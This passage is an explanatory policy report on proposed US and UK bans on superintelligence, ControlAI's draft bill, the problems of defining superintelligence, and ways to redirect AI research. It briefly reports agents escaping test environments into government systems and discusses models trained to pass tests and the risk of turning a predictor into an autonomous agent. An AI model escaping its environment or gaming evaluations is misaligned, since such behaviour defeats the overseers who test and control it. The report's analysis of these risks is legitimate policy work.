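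The offence of recklessness would cover people who had no such purpose. Prosecutors would have to show that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or helping others develop it. They would also have to show that the developer failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

If a company trained a model to write better software and found that it had also become much better at hacking, the court would presume that there had been a substantial risk. Prosecutors would still need to prove the second part. Showing that the company had broken the government's rules on precautions at the time would be enough if the breach was connected to the risk and the company had no evidence to the contrary.

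In arguing to a court that it had not been reckless, a company could point to extra precautions meant to prevent superintelligence, but not to those meant to manage the dangers of a superintelligence after someone had built it. A laboratory could therefore get no credit for years of work on controlling such systems.

### Rules on chips, skills and automated research

Besides skills, ControlAI uses "precursor" for resources that developers need and for research aims that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft has different rules for each.

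Computing power is the main resource, and the draft sets no limit on how much anyone may use. The Home Secretary would designate suppliers, which would have to record who used their computing power, how much and, as far as the supplier knew, for what purpose. All suppliers, designated or not, would have to report any suspicion that a customer was using their chips to commit an offence. The government could use these records and reports to see where large training runs were probably taking place, but a company could exceed 10^25 operations without breaking any rule on computing power.

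For the skills, the Home Secretary would write regulations on precautions. Developers would have to filter dangerous material out of training data, avoid rewarding dangerous behaviour in training, and watch for harmless-looking abilities that could carry over into dangerous ones. The Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament how each precaution was expected to reduce the risk and why the rules went no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months. A developer who broke the rules without a reasonable excuse would face a fine, in an amount set by later regulations. The draft's clause on this fine cites the wrong subsection, one of several faulty cross-references Parliament would need to correct.

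Automated AI research is the only research aim that the Home Secretary would have to ban from the outset. The draft defines this as enabling AI systems to carry out AI research and development "to a substantial extent" while acting with material autonomy. The definition covers designing models, training methods and specialised chips, and running whole research projects. An AI has material autonomy if it decides or strongly influences the aims, designs or methods of the research and no human has specified or approved them before each important stage.

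OpenAI's staff already give agents research tasks that would take a person several hours. A researcher in the UK could still legally set such a task if they approved the agent's methods before each stage, but it would probably be illegal to give the agent a broad goal and leave it to choose and run its own experiments overnight. A company might try to meet the rule by having someone approve dozens of designs an hour without studying them. For the precursor skills, ControlAI does not count "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement, but its definition of automated research has no such condition.

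The Act would come into force three months after the monarch approved it, but its rules on skills and automated research would apply only after the Home Secretary had specified them in regulations. The draft requires the Home Secretary to make these regulations but sets no deadline.

### Stopping work before a trial

A criminal trial could come too late to prevent the harm, so the Home Secretary would also have two ways to stop work quickly. The first is a suspension notice, which could order a person or company to cease an activity or stop using particular systems or chips. The Home Secretary would have to reasonably believe that the recipient had broken the law or was likely to, and that continuing created a material risk of contributing to superintelligence.

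The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction without any suspected breach if a precursor skill in someone's AI system had reached, or was approaching, a level that posed a material risk to national security. The direction could last up to six months. The Home Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would have to review the evidence and give Parliament reasons each time.

The draft limits the emergency power more tightly than suspension notices, even though the emergency power looks more drastic. A suspension notice must state how long it lasts, but the draft sets no maximum and would not require the Home Secretary to report the notice to Parliament. The draft has no separate route of appeal against either order, so a company would have to ask a court to review whether the decision was lawful. Disobeying either order could bring two years in prison, a fine or both.

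Inspectors could enter a company's business premises, copy records and test AI systems. They could stop the company from watching or recording the tests, presumably so that it could not train its models to pass them. The Home Secretary would also have to set up protection for whistleblowers and a scheme for companies to report accidental breaches without being prosecuted, provided they had taken the required measures.

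### UK penalties and reach

People who developed, deployed or operated a superintelligence could face life in prison. So could anyone who intentionally carried out automated AI research, even if it never produced a dangerous system. The judge would have to consider the offender's role, seniority, cooperation and efforts to reduce the risk. Employees who took part could also be guilty, unless they showed that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

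A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. One with a turnover of £40 billion could be fined up to £4 billion, plus about £5.5 million for each further day the offence continued. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved and order their destruction, unless investigators needed something as evidence.

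The ban on building superintelligence would bind the British state as well as private companies. It would apply when a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work took place in the UK. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could therefore commit an offence by designing and managing a training run, even if the chips were in the United States. Work done wholly abroad would be legal under the draft, so a company could escape the ban by moving its research out of the UK.

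Partly for that reason, the Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban, hold an international meeting of ministers at least twice a year and report to Parliament on progress. The government would also have to prepare plans for what to do if a superintelligence emerged, at home or abroad, and rehearse them every six months.

Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, one introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The government declined to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day Sobel introduced it. A week later, after more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill,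 the government repeated that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

The Commons debated the subject again on 26 October, and the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use the debate to call for binding limits on the most powerful systems, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026). The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was due on 13 November, but it is unclear what happened to the bill that day.

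### The Commons committee's alternative

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, starts from the more modest concern that AI won't spread throughout the British economy unless people trust it. The committee's Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs want AI to spread, but they cite recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments and got into government systems.

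They identify ten gaps in the UK's approach, including one they call "Power to stop". Others concern access to models, controls on training and internal use, evidence of safety before release, and mandatory incident reporting. A regulator with this power could halt a particular model without proof that its developer was working toward superintelligence. ControlAI's emergency directions would have a similar effect, but the government could create a power to stop without adopting the rest of Sobel's bill.

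A committee report has no legal force. Ministers normally reply within two months, which in this case would be by mid-January 2027.

| Measure | What it would stop | Who would enforce it | Maximum penalty | When the halt would end | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence, plus all training at or above 10^25 operations during the pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Ban: never. Pause: when the department has a full staff and clear rules | Unveiled 23 September; lapses in January |
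| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Secretary of Energy; Secretary of Commerce for exports | No fines or prison terms | When new laws meet its conditions and expressly end it | Referred to Senate committee 25 March; lapses in January |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Nothing; it offers voluntary guidelines | Nobody | None | Does not apply | Introduced 3 September; lapses in January |
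| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK, ControlAI's draft) | Superintelligence, automated AI research and deliberate work on precursor skills | Home Secretary and the courts | Life in prison; £18 million or 10% of turnover | Ban: never. Emergency directions: after six months unless renewed | Introduced 8 September; outcome of second reading unclear |
| *Guardrails for growth* (UK committee report) | Particular models, if the government creates a power to stop | A regulator | Depends on later legislation | Depends on later legislation | Awaiting the government's reply |

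## Can a law define superintelligence before it exists?

Legislators can define a technology that nobody has built by what it would be able to do. They can also pick something that developers need in order to build it, such as a large amount of computing power, and restrict that. The American and British bills use both methods. The weaknesses are easiest to see in particular cases, so suppose a court had to decide whether a ban covered these four imaginary systems:

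- a frontier model on sale in late 2026, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations
- a mathematics system, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that proves theorems better than any mathematician and does nothing else
- a modest model, trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, that a customer runs as 5,000 cooperating agents
- an open-weight model, trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, that a stranger strips of its safeguards and cheaply retrains to break into computers

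A sensible ban would allow the mathematics system but cover the agents if they became dangerous as a group. It might leave the stranger to ordinary laws against hacking. Supporters of a ban disagree about the frontier model, since some want to stop the next generation of models and others only want to stop something far beyond it.

### Ability across many domains

One of the two definitions in the US bill compares AI with people across most domains or tasks. Sanders and Casar's early summary used the words "match or exceed", but press accounts of the later text, including *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), use "exceeds", so the sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition.

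If the ban covered systems that only match people, nobody could ever legally build AGI in the United States. If it covered only systems that exceed people, a company with a charter could build AGI once the pause ended.

The broader wording might cover products already on sale. The North Dakota Legislative Council (2026) told the state's lawmakers in July that experts disagree about whether anyone has achieved AGI. By September, according to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, OpenAI's president had declared that the AGI era had arrived, and a prosecutor could quote that declaration in court.

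Frontier models are the hardest case. Stanford's AI Index concluded in 2026 that they "meet or exceed human capabilities" on PhD-level science questions and competition mathematics, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). The same paper notes that professionals routinely sustain much longer tasks than AI completes, and warns that a benchmark score is not the same thing as a capability. Whether a model met the legal definition would depend on who drew up the list of domains, and on whether the model was compared with an average adult or a specialist. A model that outperforms people at mathematics but not at law or nursing is ahead in one domain out of three. If mathematics is split into algebra, geometry and statistics, the same model is ahead in three out of five, a majority.

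The mathematics system falls outside the definition, as it should, unless a court counts every kind of theorem as a separate task. S. 2938, a Senate bill on testing advanced AI, would exclude the system more clearly. According to Congress Docket, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance.

The court would first have to decide whether the 5,000 agents were one system or many. Each agent might be much less capable than a specialist, while together they finish projects that no single person could. The court would then have to decide whether to compare them with one person or with an organisation of 5,000 people.

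The sponsors' summary also covers systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. This stops a company from releasing a model just below the limit and letting others modify it to exceed the limit. It also makes the company responsible for every easy improvement that anyone might later invent. S. 2938 spreads responsibility more widely by defining a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system, according to the text on Congress.wiki. That would include outsiders who retrain a model, but only if the model is very large.

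### Power over people and governments

The other US definition depends on whether an AI could destroy or disempower humanity. The definition in ControlAI's UK draft depends on whether it could neutralise, or merely circumvent, the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Both are close to what advocates fear, and neither requires testing machines against people.

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's post, objects that a rule defined by an outcome such as human extinction cannot apply until it is too late, since "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". Neither bill has quite this problem, because a system would qualify by what it could do, before it had done anything. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the system could defeat a government it had never attacked. Nobody can test that safely, so a jury would have to infer it from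 much smaller tests.

On present evidence, the frontier model falls outside the US definition. The UK result is less certain because "circumvent" sets a low bar. A model that breaks into computers and hides its tracks circumvents the police in some sense, although prosecutors would also have to show that it could seriously damage national security. The draft also does not make clear whether a system has to outmatch all four authorities or only one.

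The UK definition could also cover things that nobody would call superintelligent. Software that controlled a large swarm of armed drones might be able to neutralise British troops, even if it did nothing else well and a general was in command throughout. Since the ban would bind the state, the Ministry of Defence might break it by developing such a weapon. That is very different from the rogue power "under no one's command" that Sobel described to Parliament, as Pinsent Masons reported. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency, has a better definition in this respect. It covers systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", which excludes a weapon that obeys orders.

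The mathematics system would normally fall outside both definitions, but it might qualify in the UK if it discovered a fast way to break the encryption that intelligence services rely on.

These definitions suit the agents better than a comparison with human ability does, because the concern is the damage the whole group could do. ControlAI defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify, which is broad enough to include a group. But a customer assembled this group, and the draft punishes people for operating a superintelligence only if they do so intentionally. The stranger's hacking model would probably be too weak to meet either definition.

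Gradual disempowerment would also escape the UK ban, since it never requires an AI to defeat the police or the army.

### Training compute

A compute threshold is much clearer. Before a training run starts, a company knows roughly how many operations it will take, so it can tell whether the run is legal. But the threshold can still cover the wrong systems. The US bill's limit of 10^25 operations would catch the frontier model, but it would also wrongly catch the mathematics system and miss the agents and the hacking model. A limit of 10^26, the figure in S. 2938, would miss all four.

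Any fixed compute limit also gets weaker every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a law that sets its limit at 10^26 operations today would have to lower it by a factor of 216, to about 4.6 × 10^23, after three years to bar the same capability. A capability that takes 10^26 operations now would need less compute than even the US bill's lower limit in about 15 months.

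The estimates range from twofold to sixfold a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses threefold. After three years, the limit would fall only to about 1.3 × 10^25 at twofold, and to 3.7 × 10^24 at threefold. A pause might slow these gains, because researchers need compute to test new methods. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also notes that AI may automate this kind of research relatively early, which would speed up the gains.

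Lowering the limit on a schedule, to keep up with better methods, would soon restrict people who are far from the frontier. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 4.6 × 10^23 needs 134 chips, which would have cost roughly $4 million at 2025 prices. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that.

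A threshold of 10^26 operations may already be too high to cover some leading models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that to train. Many took "considerably less", and the figures include post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum discussion. One commenter there noted that the largest Claude models could still have used more. The US bill's limit of 10^25 would catch any model above that level, but Kaplan gave only an upper bound, so outsiders can't tell how many models would fall below both limits.

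Compute used after training weakens the measure further. A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or choose the best of several attempts, without changing the number of operations used to train it. Counting the operations used to run the model wouldn't help much either. Suppose the modest model has 50 billion weights. It needs about two operations per weight, or 10^11 in total, for each word or word fragment it processes. If each of the 5,000 agents processes ten million fragments, the project takes 5 × 10^21 operations, 1/400 of the number used in training. The customer could repeat the project about 1,600 times before training and use together reached 10^25.

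OpenAI's Pachocki has proposed that companies adopt shared limits based on measures including pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Lower is better. Pretraining loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, but not gains from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. Kaplan also thinks developers could shift the figure by changing how they train and test, and that a limit on loss would push them toward reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

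### Dangerous skills and automated research

The UK draft's rules on precursor skills cover the stranger who retrained the open-weight model, because that was deliberate work on a listed skill. They do not cover the mathematics system. They cover the agents if an evaluator tests them together, but a test of one agent might find nothing worrying. The frontier model could stay on sale even if it were already good at hacking, because the draft penalises improving a listed skill. Its developer would risk a penalty only when training a more capable successor.

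A developer needs to know before a training run whether it will produce such an improvement, but nobody can measure a skill in a model that doesn't exist yet. Tests for help with biological weapons, for example, require a working model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical test in which novices attempt a simulation of some of the steps, with and without access to a model, and evaluators compare their success. Pretraining loss helps a developer forecast a model's general strength, but it can't reliably show whether that strength will include manipulating people. In 2025 the funder Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected of them.

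Developers can still test smaller versions of a model, its predecessor, and unfinished versions during training. These tests might reveal a dangerous trend in time to stop, which is more realistic than asking for a prediction on the first day. The UK draft's precautions on data and rewards partly allow for the uncertainty, but its rule on harmless-looking abilities that carry over into dangerous ones again makes it unclear what the law covers. Repairing software requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it, so regulators could end up restricting programming ability in general.

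The ban on automated AI research covers how people work, so regulators don't need to predict a model's abilities to apply it. An inspector could check records of who chose and who approved each experiment. It is unclear how much automation counts as "a substantial extent". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how much AI research is performed by AI, and a regulator could base a numerical limit on something similar. But the draft has no minimum size, so a student who let an agent choose and run experiments overnight to improve a small speech-recognition model could break the same rule as a frontier laboratory. A laboratory whose staff approved every stage could build something far more dangerous without breaking it.

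The table leaves out this last rule, because the result would depend on how people built each system.

| Definition or limit | Frontier model | Mathematics system | 5,000 agents | Retrained hacking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people across a broad range (US summary) | Arguably caught | Escapes | Unclear | Probably escapes |
| Exceeds people in most domains (US bill, as reported) | Disputed | Escapes | Unclear | Escapes |
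| Can disempower humanity (US bill) | Escapes on present evidence | Escapes | Escapes unless proved dangerous as a group | Escapes |
| Can overcome or evade the authorities (UK draft) | Possibly caught | Escapes unless it can break encryption | Possibly caught | Probably escapes |
| 10^25 operations | Caught | Caught | Escapes | Escapes |
| 10^26 operations | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
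| Deliberate work on a listed skill (UK draft) | Caught if its developer worked on one | Escapes | Possibly caught | The person who retrained it is caught |

### Would the law give people fair warning?

These uncertainties matter more when a mistake can lead to prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide case by case. An engineer who starts a training run today doesn't know what the model will be able to do in three months, so a ban defined by ability could make the run a crime without anyone knowing it at the time. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, but they can interpret an unclear offence narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights.

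In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law on crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined typical crime. The Court added that a law can normally apply such a standard to what a defendant actually did. By that reasoning, a charge of recklessly risking superintelligence would be much stronger if it rested on specific conduct, such as ignoring a test that showed a model breaking out of its environment, than if it depended on how a model might perform against humanity in general.

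Supporters reply that the law often relies on categories that need expert interpretation, a point the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes in the petition quoted by Resistbot. The people at risk of prosecution are also specialists with lawyers. Above all, Parliament or Congress can pass a general law and leave regulators to publish detailed rules on precursors. American drug law already lets the Attorney General add substances to a list of controlled drugs that people can look up.

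The reply is good in principle, but the UK draft does not fully follow it. An improvement in a listed skill counts if an expert would consider it meaningful on the evidence available at the time. Regulations may set thresholds, but these serve only as evidence that is "not conclusive". A developer could therefore stay below every published threshold and still face prosecution if an expert considered its improvement meaningful.

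Parliament could solve this by making it legal to stay below the thresholds. Developers would then have fair warning, but also an incentive to train models that scored just under a threshold and were dangerous in some other way. The lawyer worries about this kind of evasion but still wants precise thresholds, combined with strict liability, under which a company that crossed a threshold would be liable whatever it intended. Strict liability is much easier to defend when the threshold is a number of operations than when it is an expert's opinion.

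Frequent changes to the thresholds would make evasion harder. Most regulations under the UK draft would take effect unless Parliament objected, whereas under S. 2938 the Secretary of Energy would have to issue a rule, and Congress approve it, to change the definition of advanced AI. With methods improving sixfold a year, a compute limit that takes 12 months to change will be six times too high by the time it is changed.

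A licensing system avoids part of the problem because the offence can be conducting a training run above a published limit without permission, so no jury has to decide whether a system is superintelligent. The US bill's pause and charters work roughly like this. The new department's staff would still have to decide which systems to approve, and they would need better tests than the ones Open Philanthropy found inadequate.

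## What would it mean to redirect the research instead of stopping it?

A government could let companies keep building new AI but change which kinds are legal, cheap or profitable. Supporters of this approach usually want some prohibition as well. For example, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* calls for a law that would ban the pursuit of superintelligence but let "specialised and tool-like AI development thrive". The main proposals differ in what researchers would build instead.

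### AI that stays a tool

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) attributes the most acute dangers to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world with little human oversight. Generality is a wide range of uses, including tasks the developer never trained the system for. Intelligence, as Aguirre uses the word, means performing at the level of a human expert. A self-driving car has autonomy but little generality. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has only intelligence.

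Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, uses the term "Tool AI" for systems that lack at least one of the three properties. His rules are stricter for systems that have more of these properties. Many of the rules require a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Strong properties | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | No requirement | No requirement |
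| One | No requirement | Depends on the use; may need an approved safety case |
| Two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm; a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| Any, if above 10^27 operations in training or 10^20 a second in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

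Of the four imaginary systems, the mathematics system has one strong property, so its developer could train it freely. The frontier model arguably has all three, so its developer would need approval in advance. The speed limit would not restrict the 5,000 agents. If each agent processes 100 word fragments a second, the group performs 5 × 10^16 operations a second, which is 1/2,000 of the limit.

The cap on training is a hundred times higher than the limit in the US bill, but Aguirre counts more computation toward it. A model's total includes the computation used to train any larger model that supplied its training data, so a company could not avoid the cap by training a huge model and teaching a smaller one to copy it.

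Narrow systems can need very little computation. AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4, according to Aguirre. A narrow system can still be dangerous, and Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a stricter tier even if it took no actions itself.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio wants to build AI that is general and intelligent but not autonomous. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing Scientist AI, whose central part, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work.

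Software first rewrites the training material to separate facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data would record only that the company said so, and the Predictor would have to judge separately whether the claim was true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as a person would, and may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Bengio and colleagues hope to avoid this by training a model to explain what people say instead of imitating it.

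Training then rewards the Predictor only for explaining a fixed set of data. Developers who train chatbots on human ratings reward answers that please users, but the Predictor gets no reward for pleasing users or for what happens after someone acts on its answers. It could forecast what a manipulative person would do, but its training would not have rewarded it for manipulating anyone.

Separate software decides what to do with the predictions. Suppose an AI agent proposes installing a patch. The Predictor estimates the chance of a particular harm with and without the patch, and the software blocks the installation if the odds rise too much. If the estimates were 2 percent with the patch and 0.1 percent without it, the odds of harm would be about 20 times higher with the patch, so a tenfold limit would stop the installation.

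Under certain assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors that score equally well on the data, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a thousand. They expect both numbers to be small because a Predictor would have to understate the danger many times in a coordinated way to contribute to a disaster. That is very unlikely to happen by accident, and nothing in the training favours it.

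The proof does not supply either number, and its result is only as reliable as those numbers. A single mechanism inside the network might produce coordinated errors across thousands of questions, so dangerous Predictors might be much more common than the argument suggests. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a hidden mechanism remains a concern, but they think it would have to show up in the Predictor's explanations or in a pattern of wrong predictions that training penalises.

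The design is also unfinished. The paper sets requirements for the software that rewrites the data but offers no completed algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero announced a donation of computing power from Nvidia, which LawZero needed to train and test core components at scale (LawZero, 2026).

### Defensive technology and safety budgets

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in 2023 that societies speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. His examples included sturdier infrastructure, protection against pandemics, computer security and better ways to check information. Funding these does not require a definition of superintelligence, and they would be useful even if it never arrived. The proposal resembles the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues favour, and is similarly weak against a system that could plan around human defences.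 By January 2025 Buterin wanted stronger measures in reserve, suggesting legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 paper in *Science*, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

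ControlAI's draft contains no such requirement. In July 2023 OpenAI voluntarily pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible in May 2024.

### Money, liability and licences

Public funding is the gentlest way for a government to steer research because it forces no one to take part. In 2025 Canada joined a British project that offers researchers grants of up to C$1.8 million, computing power and private investment for work on keeping advanced AI under human oversight (Government of Canada, 2025). In September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to Yoshua Bengio's research lab, LawZero (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership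 in Canada. The Canadian minister Evan Solomon had argued that safety research must "evolve alongside capability", The Logic reported in *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*.

The whole commitment is a lot of money for one laboratory, but it is about a thousandth, or less, of one year's investment in AI, which Aguirre put at hundreds of billions of dollars a year in 2025. That much money can start a new line of research but can't draw most researchers away from the old one.

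Governments could also influence research through what they buy. A tax office might buy only systems that need a person's approval before each important decision. This would matter most in markets such as defence, where the state is a major customer.

Tax rules could influence companies that sell nothing to the state. Suppose a profitable British company spends £1 billion on research into general, autonomous systems and deducts it from its taxable profits. At a 25 percent tax rate, the research costs the company £750 million after tax. If the government disallowed the deduction for such research, the cost would rise by a third, to £1 billion. A company with no taxable profits would not be affected at first.

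Liability is central to Aguirre's plan because a legislature could change it quickly. He would apply strict liability to any harm from a system with all three properties. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems could apply to stay under the ordinary rules, which usually require the victim to prove fault. Suppose an agent would save a company $10 million a year but carried a 1 in 50 chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damages would be $20 million, so the company would do better with a tool. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected damages would be only $1 million, and the company would choose the agent.

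Liability works only if the company can pay. A firm worth $5 billion can't lose more than that, whether it causes $5 billion of damage or destroys a country. Aguirre therefore wants executives to be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and courts to be able to order a stop to dangerous work. He accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest risks and wants licensing to address those.

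Licences could also carry conditions that steer research. For example, the new department in the US bill could grant charters only to companies that spent a minimum share of their budgets on safety research or required human approval of certain actions.

### Can developers remove one skill and keep the rest?

The precautions on precursor skills in Section 13 of ControlAI's draft would redirect research through rules on training data, rewards and abilities that carry over to other tasks. These precautions would have to be proportionate to the risk, so a hospital training a model to read scans should have to do much less than a company training a general-purpose programming model.

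In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI did something close to what the rules on data and rewards would require. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company's model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training was scaled up. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it planned to publish as an open-weight model, but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

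Moonshot then tested the effect of the cuts by having the model try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the previous model, K3, 33.3 percent.

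The cuts therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, but they doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. A harder test might have shown a larger effect, since the unfiltered version was already close to a perfect score. Programming still improved, with the score on Moonshot's test of long coding projects rising from 55.95 percent for K3 to 61.2 percent, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier's account gives no coding score for the unfiltered version, so it is hard to judge how much the cuts affected programming.

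A developer in the UK with the same results might have met the requirements on data and rewards and still produced the kind of improvement section 13 is meant to prevent. In a trial for recklessness, the court would have to consider whether the company had ignored its own test results. The duty to manage abilities that carry over would be the hardest to meet, because the model probably gained much of its remaining hacking skill from ordinary programming.

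Moonshot had a more modest goal than section 13. It wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard the cuts helped. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, and K3.1 Pro scored higher than that without the cuts and lower with them. But anyone who wanted a stronger hacking model could download DeepSeek's or retrain K3.1 Pro on the kind of data Moonshot had removed.

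Filtering seems to work better on specialised knowledge. Instructions for handling a dangerous pathogen contain many facts that a model rarely needs for anything else, whereas hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and the models resisted relearning the missing knowledge when trained on up to 300 million word fragments of such text. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

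### Would the research stay redirected?

A short program could turn a predictor into an agent. It would list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate which was most likely to achieve a goal, carry that one out and repeat. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't rule out this use of their Predictor. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. He suggests training systems that have limited ability to plan or that avoid questions about what to do.

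Aguirre proposes that the law count a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it so. This closes the loophole, but it would put most capable general models in the tier for systems with all three properties, and mainly narrow or weak systems would still count as tools. Scientist AI would also need strict control of its weights, since anyone who stole them could run the Predictor without the software that blocks harmful actions.

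Even if the conversion were difficult, many customers would prefer agents. If an agent takes 600 steps overnight and an employee needs a minute to check each one, the checks take ten hours. A company that skipped the checks would beat a more careful rival. This is a strong objection to voluntary redirection but a weaker one to a law that binds both companies. Aguirre adds that limits on computation would make smaller, specialised systems more attractive, and that the cost of running large models already pushes companies towards them. Neither argument resolves the problem of a competitor in a country without such a law.

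Safety research can also make AI more capable. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback to make models do what people wanted, and this training also made chatbots useful enough to sell to millions. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to help with forming hypotheses and other scientific work, so it could presumably speed up AI research too. A company that had to spend a third of its budget on safety could count work it would have done anyway. This is much less of a problem with securing weights or testing for dangerous abilities, which add little to what a model can do. A budget rule could count only work of that kind, but officials would have to keep deciding what qualified.

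Officials might decide badly. Few researchers in 2015 guessed that predicting the next word would lead to today's frontier models, and few officials would have. Liability leaves officials the least to decide, because companies choose their own research and pay for the harm. Funding requires more decisions from officials, but a bad choice mostly wastes money, and governments can limit the damage by backing several designs and taking outside advice, as the British project does through an expert advisory board. A bad training rule could hold back useful work at every company it covers. The evidence for filtering out knowledge of biological weapons is considerably better than the evidence for filtering out hacking, yet section 13 would impose the same three kinds of precaution for both.

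## Could one country enforce a halt on its own companies?

Officials would have to find the forbidden work, prove what it was and stop it, regardless of how a legislature defined it. Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they need scarce chips and a great deal of electricity. Small experiments are harder to find because they need little of either, and so are new ideas for algorithms, which need none.

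### Finding the chips

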